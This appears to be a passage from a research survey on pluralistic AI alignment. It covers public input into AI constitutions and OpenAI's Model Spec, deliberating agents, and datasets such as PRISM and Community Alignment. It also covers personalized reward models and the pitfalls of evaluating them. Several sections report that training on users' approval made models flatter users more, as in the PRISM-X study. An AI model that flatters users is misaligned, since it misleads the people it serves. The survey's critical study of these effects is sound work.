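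*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process promising, but also a kind of majority rule. The formula does protect the smaller of the two groups, because no statement could pass with less than 72% agreement in either. Like the Community Notes rule, it does little for a minority spread across both groups, because a statement that 95% of each group accepts still scores 0.90. The result also depends on how many groups the algorithm finds. With two groups, 85% agreement in each is enough to pass, but with five it would take 94%.

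### From statements to a constitution

The researchers chose the cut-off of 0.723 to match the length of Anthropic's constitution, not because of any theory of how much agreement a rule needs. That constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95. They feared that a constitution of a very different length might not work with their training method. The median statement scored 0.70, just below the cut-off. If votes were spread evenly, a score near the cut-off had a standard error of about 0.05, so chance probably decided whether many of the statements near it were included.

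Three people then merged similar statements. Ten statements about bias and objectivity, for example, became four principles. Merging affects training because an idea that appears in more principles has more influence on the simulated annotator's choices. Anthropic's constitution uses the word "harmless" six times. Huang and colleagues decided not to let repetition count in the public version, since people often submitted an idea without knowing that somebody else already had. As a result, the list does not show which principles people cared about most. The researchers mention giving principles with higher GAC scores more weight in training, but they did not do this.

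The list also doesn't settle conflicts between principles. Under one principle, answers should be clear and concise. Under another, they should give balanced information that reflects all sides of a situation. In the D/M/S example, the first would tend to favour S and the second D. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model, and acknowledge that these decisions need much more human input.

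### Two constitutions compared

The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. They estimated that about half of the concepts in the two documents overlapped, partly because of the example statements. The public constitution emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more than Anthropic's did. It more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

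| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU, % correct) | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K, % correct) | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The Elo scores come from people who chatted with two models at once and chose the better response. A lead of 22 points means winning about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call the models equivalent, although the difference in harmlessness was just statistically significant. (Their table labels this row "harmfulness", but their discussion treats a higher score as better.)

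The clearest improvement was on BBQ, a test that asks questions without giving enough information to answer them and checks whether a model relies on stereotypes. The public model was less biased in all nine categories, and its bias fell by a comparatively large amount for disability, which fits its constitution. But only one model was trained on each constitution, so the experiment can't show how much the scores would vary between training runs.

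OpinionQA compares a model's answers to opinion poll questions with those of different groups of Americans. On this test, the models trained on the two constitutions had similar political leanings, but the public model matched every group less well, from very conservative to very liberal, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. People may well want a chatbot to withhold opinions even on questions where they have their own, so a model can follow the public's rules and still do worse at distributional pluralism.

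The public model was more likely to answer contested questions of fact. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. Examples like this are only indirect evidence that the model followed its constitution, because the researchers had no direct measure of this. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow specific principles.

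Participants mostly agreed with one another. On the median statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed differed by 75 percentage points. Huang and colleagues suggest that public participation could transcend partisan divides, but broad wording probably explains some of the agreement. One principle is to choose the response with "the most good qualities", which few people would oppose but which does little to settle which response is better.

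### Public input on OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI, whose public Model Spec describes how its models should behave, asked people about specific responses instead. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it surveyed about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four responses to each prompt, explained the rankings and rated possible criteria for a good answer. Participants could write in their own language but had to be able to read English.

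To compare these rankings with the Spec, OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses according to the Spec's rules. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and disagreements mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure measures agreement only with one model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced this reading, which could have inflated the figure.

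OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new rules. In the first, a reasoning model proposed changes to the Spec and kept those that brought the model's rankings closer to people's. In the second, a researcher read the feedback and drafted changes, and a model checked whether people's explanations supported them. The researcher caught things the automated method missed, such as how people want a chatbot to treat indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided what to adopt. The company did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

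OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by an outside vendor, lists some of the decisions:

| Proposal | Decision |
|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whichever politician, party or campaign it concerns | Adopted, with a ban on manipulation that exploits the traits of a person or group |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular audiences | Not adopted, because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting |
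| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred until OpenAI has done more work on safeguards, although it agreed with the aim |

OpenAI accepted a clarification but did not adopt two requests that were more consequential and had considerable support. Its argument was reasonable, because people who judge one response at a time can't see the effect of millions of tailored political messages. But a company could use the same argument to set aside almost any result it disliked.

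*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published the criteria from the same study. Participants rated each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. The full dataset has about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, and many of the criteria conflict. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, mutually compatible criteria per prompt.

In one prompt, a manager asks how to avoid hiring women without being sued. On average, participants wanted the chatbot to state a clear moral objection but also keep a neutral, non-judgmental tone. The short version contains neither criterion. Under the short version, the chatbot should warn about the legal risks, challenge the stereotype, mention the benefits of women in leadership and not encourage job advertisements aimed only at men. These instructions are useful but leave open whether the chatbot should pass moral judgment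 on the manager. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

The full version keeps the conflicts, but it can count one person's strong opinion almost as much as the shared view of 16 people. To score a response, it multiplies each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. When a participant added a criterion, only that participant rated it. If that rating was 10, the criterion contributes 10 points, while one that 16 people rated 6 on average contributes 12.

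Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores with 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring response in a little over 60% of comparisons. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking on about 75% of pairs, so they are a better guide to average opinion than to what any particular person wants.

### Agents that deliberate for people

Neither project let participants discuss the rules with one another. Few people have time for such discussions, and *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could hold them on people's behalf. An agent interviews a person about a policy and then represents them in a discussion with other people's agents. After each round, a separate "policy writer" model revises a draft. Such agents could also discuss technical questions, or confidential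 information that a company can't share with the public.

The researchers first tried this with simulated people, whose agents had to write rules for swarms of AI agents. All 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. To create disagreement, they asked the agents to divide a budget among four priorities, so that more money for one meant less for another. These results may not carry over to real people, but they fit the suspicion that it is easy to agree on general wording.

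In 5,947 budget discussions, Anthis and colleagues measured each simulated person's influence by how much of the group's final budget matched the one they wanted. Someone who wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and got an equal split would score 80 out of 100. People had more influence if they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Exaggerating the numbers helped less than stating them honestly. Agents that spoke later or were based on Claude Opus 5 also did better, while those based on Mistral Large did worse. Two people with the same views could therefore have different amounts of influence because one gave better instructions or had a better model.

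In the main study, 746 people in the United States tried three ways of setting an AI safety budget. They rated their satisfaction with each from 1 to 10.

| Process | What happens | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | The participant debates with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | An agent interviews the participant and debates for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | One model interviews the participant and decides alone | 6.1 |

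Most participants preferred to take part themselves. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The satisfaction figure comes from a questionnaire after each process, on which agents gained 0.26 standard deviations over the single AI and direct discussion gained 0.38. It was 58% when participants compared the three processes directly, and only 40% in ratings made during the process. The difference in perceived fairness between agents and direct discussion was not statistically significant.

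Direct discussion here meant talking to AI agents, so the study didn't compare agents with an ordinary meeting. Participants were evenly split on whether they would prefer discussion with other people or using an agent. They generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, and differences in perceived accuracy explained almost none of the satisfaction gap. Being present may matter to people for its own sake. It also gives them more chance to reconsider, since participants changed their preferred budgets by 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after using an agent. About 80% were moderately or extremely worried that somebody could manipulate a system like this.

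### A floor beneath public preferences

All these projects assume that a model should follow the public's preferences if they are collected properly. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is the wrong goal. They write that many societies work badly because of what their members value, and that a model that reproduces those values will reproduce the failures. They want every model to meet a fixed minimum standard, whatever people prefer. The model should aim for competence, meaning that it solves the user's problem, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and respect for the law. Developers could adapt language, style and many legitimate trade-offs between values to different groups, as long as the model still met the minimum standard.

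The limits apply regardless of any gain in competence. A model may help write a persuasive sales pitch, but it must not invent a customer's testimonial. It also must not lie for the user's own good, for example by exaggerating how well a treatment works so that the user keeps taking it. If no answer satisfies all the limits, the model refuses.

Kazeev and Phan's best evidence is the gap between what people say they want and what they reward. Users say they want accurate and honest answers, but training on their approval encourages flattery. Similarly, adapting a model to a place where bribery is normal would push it towards helping with bribes. This is a strong argument against relying only on ratings of responses, but a weaker one against asking people for principles. Kazeev and Phan describe the floor as what people want on reflection, and the participants on Polis did ask for truthfulness,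 honesty and obedience to the law.

One objection is that someone has to choose the floor. Kazeev and Phan list democratic legitimacy and cultural bias among the objections to their proposal. They answer in part that each limit has an outside standard, such as a model's record in forecasting or whether its stated confidence matches its internal probabilities. These standards can be used to check whether a model is accurate, but not to decide how strictly to enforce a limit or what to do about an unjust law. Kazeev and Phan also accept a compromise on honesty, because users would abandon an assistant that refused to write any sales pitch. So even on their account, someone must decide how much spin to allow, and that decision depends partly on what users will accept.

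In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that nobody can judge whether a system is aligned without asking for whom, how closely and with what trade-offs. Developers, users and people affected by a system want different things, so he treats alignment as a continuing problem of governance, in which affected communities need ways to contest decisions. On this view, a floor may still be a good idea, but its legitimacy depends on who can change it.

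Companies already set some rules that users can't change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes these hard rules from defaults, which users can change. The hard rules mostly prohibit actions such as contributing to catastrophic or physical harm and breaking the law. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 study that the higher a rule stood in this hierarchy, the less likely the company was to adopt public proposals to change it. The public therefore had the least influence on the rules that individual users can't change.

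### Who takes part and who decides

The companies also controlled most of the steps before the vote. Anthropic and its partner chose the country, the screening questions and the example statements, and removed statements they considered unsuitable. OpenAI chose the prompts and the language requirement. Each choice has a practical reason, and Huang and colleagues published their data so that others could check the effects. But OpenAI's study excluded people who didn't read English, and Anthropic's excluded people outside the United States, although both companies' models affect them.

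Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has bound itself to follow the public's rules in its products. Researchers in the Anthropic project told participants that their rules would directly instruct a chatbot, and did train a model on them. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 has a different origin. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic staff and several Claude models as authors, and thanks external reviewers. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review essay, the document ranks Anthropic's instructions first, then those of businesses that use Claude, then those of users. At OpenAI, staff from several departments approve the final changes to the Model Spec, and public feedback is one input among others.

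Anthropic has since consulted far more people, but about broader questions. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears, and found that 64% feared job losses from AI. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer spoke to Claude users in 159 countries. Anthropic can learn from these surveys what worries people, but respondents did not vote on rules for Claude.

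*Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* proposes that Anthropic promise to consult Amanda Askell, one of the constitution's lead authors, and the latest Claude Opus model before any change to the constitution, and to say publicly if it overrides either of them. This would make changes more visible, but the public would still have no vote. A binding public process would require a company to commit in advance to who takes part, how much agreement a rule needs, and on what grounds the company may reject the result.

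## Tests on the ratings of real people (PRISM and Community Alignment)

We can't tell how someone would judge a particular answer just from the general rules they endorse. Most experiments on serving people with different preferences avoided this problem by using simulated annotators. A stronger test needs many people's ratings of actual responses, with a record of who gave each rating. Two public datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, provide this data.

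### PRISM

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, in late 2023. They included samples of 300 British and 300 American participants, each matched to the country's census by age, gender and ethnicity. Everyone first answered a survey about their background and wrote a short description of how an AI should behave. They then held up to six conversations: two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial where they lived.

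Participants wrote their own opening prompts. Up to four of 21 language models replied, and participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The conversation continued with the model they had rated highest, which then gave two replies at a time. The researchers told the models to stay under 50 words so that length would not decide the ratings. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings.

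In the survey, most participants considered it important for a model to be factual, fluent and helpful, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed about whether a model should share their values, with scores that varied widely and averaged only 54.

In the US sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when shown beside three others. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues conclude that no single model will satisfy everybody. But the figure may also reflect differences between prompts, since participants wrote their own. One model might win on religion and another on cooking even if everyone had the same tastes. The researchers found some groups of nearly identical prompts, such as one in which 14 people asked whether God exists, and preferences still differed within them. There were too few such groups to measure how much people disagree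 overall.

### Candidate responses that are too alike

A dataset can also hide disagreement if people never see the response they would have preferred. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some users would like an answer that draws on their faith, while others would prefer a secular one. If the model writes four secular answers, users' choices among them can't reveal this difference.

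To see how often this happens, the researchers, most of whom work at Meta, surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice, and chose among four responses to each. The researchers had selected two responses that expressed opposite values and a third that balanced them. The fourth was the default answer of Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta.

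The analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One contrasts secular with traditional values, and the other self-expression with economic and physical security. In every country, people's choices centred on the balanced responses but spread in all directions. Some of the spread is due to chance, because each person's position is based on at most about 14 choices.

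The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all their answers leaned toward secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of people had preferences within the range the models covered. When a model wrote four answers independently, the set included a traditional answer 15% of the time and one emphasizing security 30% of the time. Making the models' word choices more random did not reliably help.

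Simply prompting one model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values" worked better. The researchers call this *negatively correlated sampling*, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for security.

To test whether this helps a model learn different preferences, they rewrote the responses in PRISM and used GPT-4o as a simulated annotator who always favoured one of the four values. After fine-tuning on independently written responses, models beat their original versions only about half the time, even when the responses came from PRISM's 21 models. With negatively correlated responses from a single model, they won about 70% to 90% of the time. The experiment shows that candidate responses limit what a model can learn. It doesn't show how satisfied real users would be, because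 GPT-4o also judged the comparisons.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues used the new sampling method to build Community Alignment.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Where they come from | Born in 75 countries | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| Sets of responses compared | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
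| People per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Opening responses | Independent, from up to four models | Three written together to differ, plus a default answer |

When ten people judge the same responses, researchers can separate differences between people from differences between prompts. Annotators also picked the best of four responses, which gives information about their rankings that individual pairwise votes lack. For 44% of comparisons, they explained their choice in their own words.

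Because the sampled responses were written to differ, they will divide people more than a chatbot's usual responses do. The dataset can therefore show what people disagree about, but it will tend to overstate how often they disagree in ordinary use.

### Country, group and individual

Ratings differ between countries and demographic groups. In PRISM, Llama-7B ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. Yet random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings of the top ten models, so some of these shifts may be due to chance. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) compares demographic traits and finds that rankings vary most with age. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

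Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, looked at agreement within groups. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five responses to prompts about gender. Participants scored each response for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings in total. The researchers generated the responses with a model that had no safety training, so that some would be offensive.

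Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe odds. If half of women scored a response at or above a certain toxicity level, 18% lower odds would mean that about 45% of men did.

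Members of the same group also disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. For toxicity ratings, it was 0.38 among women, 0.38 among men, 0.39 among liberals, 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among White participants and 0.44 among Black participants.

These studies all suggest that a demographic label is a weak guide to what one person wants, though none of them measures exactly how much disagreement is due to country, group and individual. A separate reward model for each country or ethnic group would still average the preferences of people who disagree. This is a reason to group people by their choices, as MaxMin-RLHF does, or to estimate each person's preferences.

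Ali and colleagues also fine-tuned seven models on ratings from different groups, and GPT-4o-mini scored the results. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. These effects are small, and the models trained on liberals' ratings may have scored higher because GPT-4o-mini's standards are closer to those of liberals.

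### When disagreement is useful information

If individuals differ this much, a developer needs to know which disagreements to keep. *Diverging Preferences*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, traces most conflicts to taste or ambiguous prompts. In 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, some annotators strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other. Most of these conflicts are unlikely to be slips. Some concerned safety. In MultiPref, 20% of the sampled conflicts were between two ways of refusing, such as a flat refusal and one that challenged the user's assumption.

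Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that language models used as judges consistently pick a winner even when people are divided. This penalizes chatbots that refuse borderline requests or ask what an ambiguous prompt means, although many people would prefer those responses. A reward model that predicts a spread of scores improved the chance of correctly telling a contested pair from an agreed one by 16 percentage points over standard reward models.

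Ali and colleagues tested what happens when developers discard disagreement. They trained models on the same toxicity ratings, combined in five ways.

| Treatment of the ratings | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | 0.158 |
| Take one person's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | 0.039 |

The paper concludes that preserving disagreement works 53% better than majority voting. But averaging, which also reduces each response's ratings to one number, did nearly as well as keeping every rating. The benefit seems to come from keeping information about how strongly people object, which a majority vote can discard. Using only unanimous cases may have done worst partly because there were so few of them. People gave different scores to about 85% of responses, although the difference could be as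 small as one point on a five-point scale. The test also measured only how toxic the models were, not how well they served people who disagreed.

### Reward models compared on the same data

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of predicting preferences, including a single reward model, a separate reward model for each user, VPL, and a shared model that learns a vector for each user. Only one of its three datasets contained human choices.

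| Dataset | Who chose | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% dissented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized Soups | Simulated annotators with opposed instructions | 100% | 98% |
| PersonalLLM | Eight existing reward models | 87% | 16% |
| Reddit TL;DR | Five people | 49% | 27% |

On the simulated data, accuracy differed between methods by as much as 36% when users strongly disagreed. The shared model with user vectors did best, beating separate reward models by up to 6%. On the human data, nearly all the methods performed about equally.

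The human test is weak because its raters left little for a personalized model to improve on. They were the five people who had contributed the most ratings to a summarization project, and each agreed with the majority 81% to 87% of the time. The result shows that large gains on simulated opponents need not carry over to real people, but it doesn't show that personalization fails with people in general.

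Averages also hid a difference between the personalized methods. One simulated user in PersonalLLM agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. For this user, the single reward model worked badly, a separate reward model worked well, and the shared model was only partly successful, since learning from other people's data helps typical users most.

Group preference optimization worked best for new users. Despite its name, it can predict one person's choices from examples. With 30 to 300 comparisons from a person, it came close to a separate reward model trained on far more data. Even 30 comparisons is three times as many as Shenfeld and colleagues expected a new user to provide.

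Personalization can also make a reward model worse at judging safety and reasoning. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already judged both well and fine-tuned it for individual users. On the two simulated datasets, it became better at predicting those users but lost up to 20% on tests of safety and reasoning. On the human data, its performance hardly changed. Some of the loss may come from training on narrow data, which can make any model worse at other tasks. The researchers tested reward models, not chatbots, but a policy trained on these rewards would be penalized less for harmful or mistaken answers.

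In newer benchmarks, reward models can often choose the answer that suits a particular user from general knowledge of what people like. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that the best models do so 70–75% of the time without knowing anything about the user. Accuracy rises to 98–99% when they are given the user's own criteria. The criteria determine which answer counts as correct, so the higher figure is a ceiling and doesn't show that a system could infer those criteria from a few choices. In *PersonaFeedback* (2025), where people judged which answers suited a described user, two general reward models averaged 76.4% and 74.4%.

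### People judge models trained on their own ratings

In *PRISM-X*, the most direct test of personalization, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries after two years. They had trained a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on each person's old ratings, representing each user by a weighted mix of shared vectors, much as LoRe mixes basis rewards. They had trained a second version on everyone's ratings together, without information about who had given them.

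Participants talked to four models without knowing which was which: both versions, the original Llama, and a model whose prompt described the participant. After one reply from each, they chose a favourite, and after longer conversations they rated all four from 0 to 100. They also said how much they would pay per week for each model.

| Model | Favourite after one reply | Rating, relative to original | Weekly price, relative to original |
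|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for each user | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Original | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Given a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Pooled training achieved three quarters of the improvement in ratings. The remaining 1.5 points were statistically significant, but after a full conversation people did not rank either model first significantly more often than the other. The poor result for descriptions may not apply to the best chatbots, because the study used smaller open models and simple prompts. Those models also wrote shorter replies, which explained much of their disadvantage.

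The small gain from individual training could mean that people mostly want the same things. Or PRISM may have given the model too little to learn from. The median participant made only 19 comparisons, and Zhang, Milli and colleagues showed that the responses were often too similar to reveal differences in values. Repeating the experiment with Community Alignment's annotators would help decide between these two explanations. Kirk, Liu and colleagues suggest a third, that a model trained on pooled ratings may already give suitable answers to people who ask about different topics.

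Both fine-tuned models flattered users more than the other two, by half a point on a ten-point scale, and more often presented themselves as a friend. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more flattery and more of this friend-like behavior, even after the researchers adjusted for length. This confirms that training on people's immediate reactions can encourage flattery. But the study combined the two fine-tuned models in this analysis, so it doesn't show whether training for each user increases flattery more than pooled training does.

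### Simulated users

Kirk, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. It received the person's demographic details, values and description of how an AI should behave. In one version it ranked the person's real conversations, and in the other it held its own conversations and ranked those.

| Who predicted the person's ranking | Correct favourite |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.0% |
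| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o reading the person's conversations | 40.1% |
| The person's own numerical ratings | 68.8% |

The last row is a rough ceiling, because people's rankings and ratings of the same conversations didn't always agree. GPT-4o was much better at predicting average preferences. Its estimates of the four models' overall popularity correlated at 0.98 or higher with those from people. But when it read the human conversations, it ranked the pooled model above the personalized one, while people ranked them the other way around, and this is the comparison that matters most for personalization.

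GPT-4o's choices also depended heavily on the order of the options. After its own conversations, it ranked the first model best 44.9% of the time and the last model best only 7.2% of the time, although the order was random. Real participants slightly preferred the last position.

When GPT-4o played the user, it tended to discuss general policy questions such as remote work, while people also raised abortion, immigration and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. The simulated users were more alike than real users and flattered the chatbot far more. Flattery from real users led the chatbot to flatter more, but flattery from simulated users led it to flatter less, so a simulated test could miss a harmful pattern that develops over a real conversation.

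These results come from a simple simulation with an older model, and newer methods may do better. The results still affect how to interpret the experiments on MaxMin-RLHF, VPL and Personalized Soups. Simulated annotators can show that an algorithm recovers known preferences, but they provide much weaker evidence that it will satisfy a particular person.

### Aggregation rules on survey answers

Srewa and colleagues' federated experiment with the Pew survey is closer to real opinion, since its groups are countries whose residents answered the questions. But training and testing used a small model's predictions of each country's answers instead of the actual answers. The researchers tried training on the maximum of the countries' rewards, in addition to the average, the minimum and adaptive weights.

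The table shows the score of the worst-served country when the model ranked the possible answers. The reward used in training differs from row to row, but every score measures agreement on the position of each answer.

| Reward used in training | Adaptive | Minimum | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of each pair of answers | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Position of each answer | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
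| Entire ranking correct | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Training on the maximum did better than training on the minimum in all three rows, even though it counts only the country already best served on each question and so should be the worst rule for a neglected country. The countries' rankings were probably similar enough that an improvement for one helped the others, and the remaining differences are probably partly chance. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may make agreement between groups unusually easy. A fairer test of these rules would need groups that want conflicting answers, as in D/M/S.

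### Totals that hide groups

A model can match a population's overall rate and still be wrong about every group in it. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, two groups have rates of 80% and 20%, and a model that swaps them gets the total exactly right but is off by 60 points for each group.

The reason is that a population's share is a weighted average of its groups' shares:

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_g w_g\,P(y\mid x,g),$$

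where $w_g$ is the proportion of people in group $g$. Errors in opposite directions cancel. If one group makes up 80% of the population, overestimating its support by 5 points exactly hides an underestimate of 20 points for the other 20%. A calibrated set of reward models can pass a test on total votes in the same way, then perform badly when a developer uses it to serve one of the groups.

Averages in real evaluations also hide differences between groups. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on PRISM and Community Alignment and checked how well it had learned the preferences of people with different levels of education. The model tended to do worse on groups with few comparisons than its overall average, which gave those groups little weight. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) tested a way to steer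 a model toward a country's opinions without human labels. On average the method worked as well as using real survey answers, but accuracy fell for Brazil and did not improve significantly for Nigeria or Russia.

Reporting each group separately helps, but results for smaller groups are less certain. Even accurate results for every group don't show that a model predicts individuals' views well, since people within a group can hold opposite views. A model can also predict its existing users' views well but represent the wider population badly if those users aren't typical of it.

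### Accurate rewards and poor policies

Many of these tests measure how often a reward model picks the response that a person preferred. But training a policy depends on which responses the model scores highest. A reward model can rank most pairs correctly and still overrate the response that training will favour.

Suppose a person ranks ten responses from best to worst, which gives 45 pairs. Reward model A puts the worst response first but orders the other nine correctly, so it gets 36 pairs right (80% accuracy). Reward model B puts the best response first and orders the other nine at random, so on average it gets 27 pairs right (60% accuracy). With a very weak KL penalty, training on A produces the worst response, while training on B produces the best.

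A stronger KL penalty reduces this danger because it stops the policy from moving entirely to one response. Testing the reward model on the policy's own responses also helps, since those are the responses whose scores will matter. The problem occurred in the kitchen experiment by Kalra and colleagues, where good predictions of users' choices led to policies that rarely did what the users wanted.

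Measuring the policy directly isn't always enough either. Imai and colleagues use the *preference margin*, the difference between the log-probabilities that a policy gives to the preferred and rejected responses. Suppose training changes these probabilities from 1% and 0.5% to 0.6% and 0.1%. The preferred response was twice as likely as the other and is now six times as likely, so the margin has increased. But the policy now produces the preferred response less often, and the margin doesn't measure whether the responses it produces instead are better or worse.

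The safest test is to have people judge what the policy writes. Of the experiments here that trained policies on human ratings, only PRISM-X did this with the people whose preferences the model had learned.
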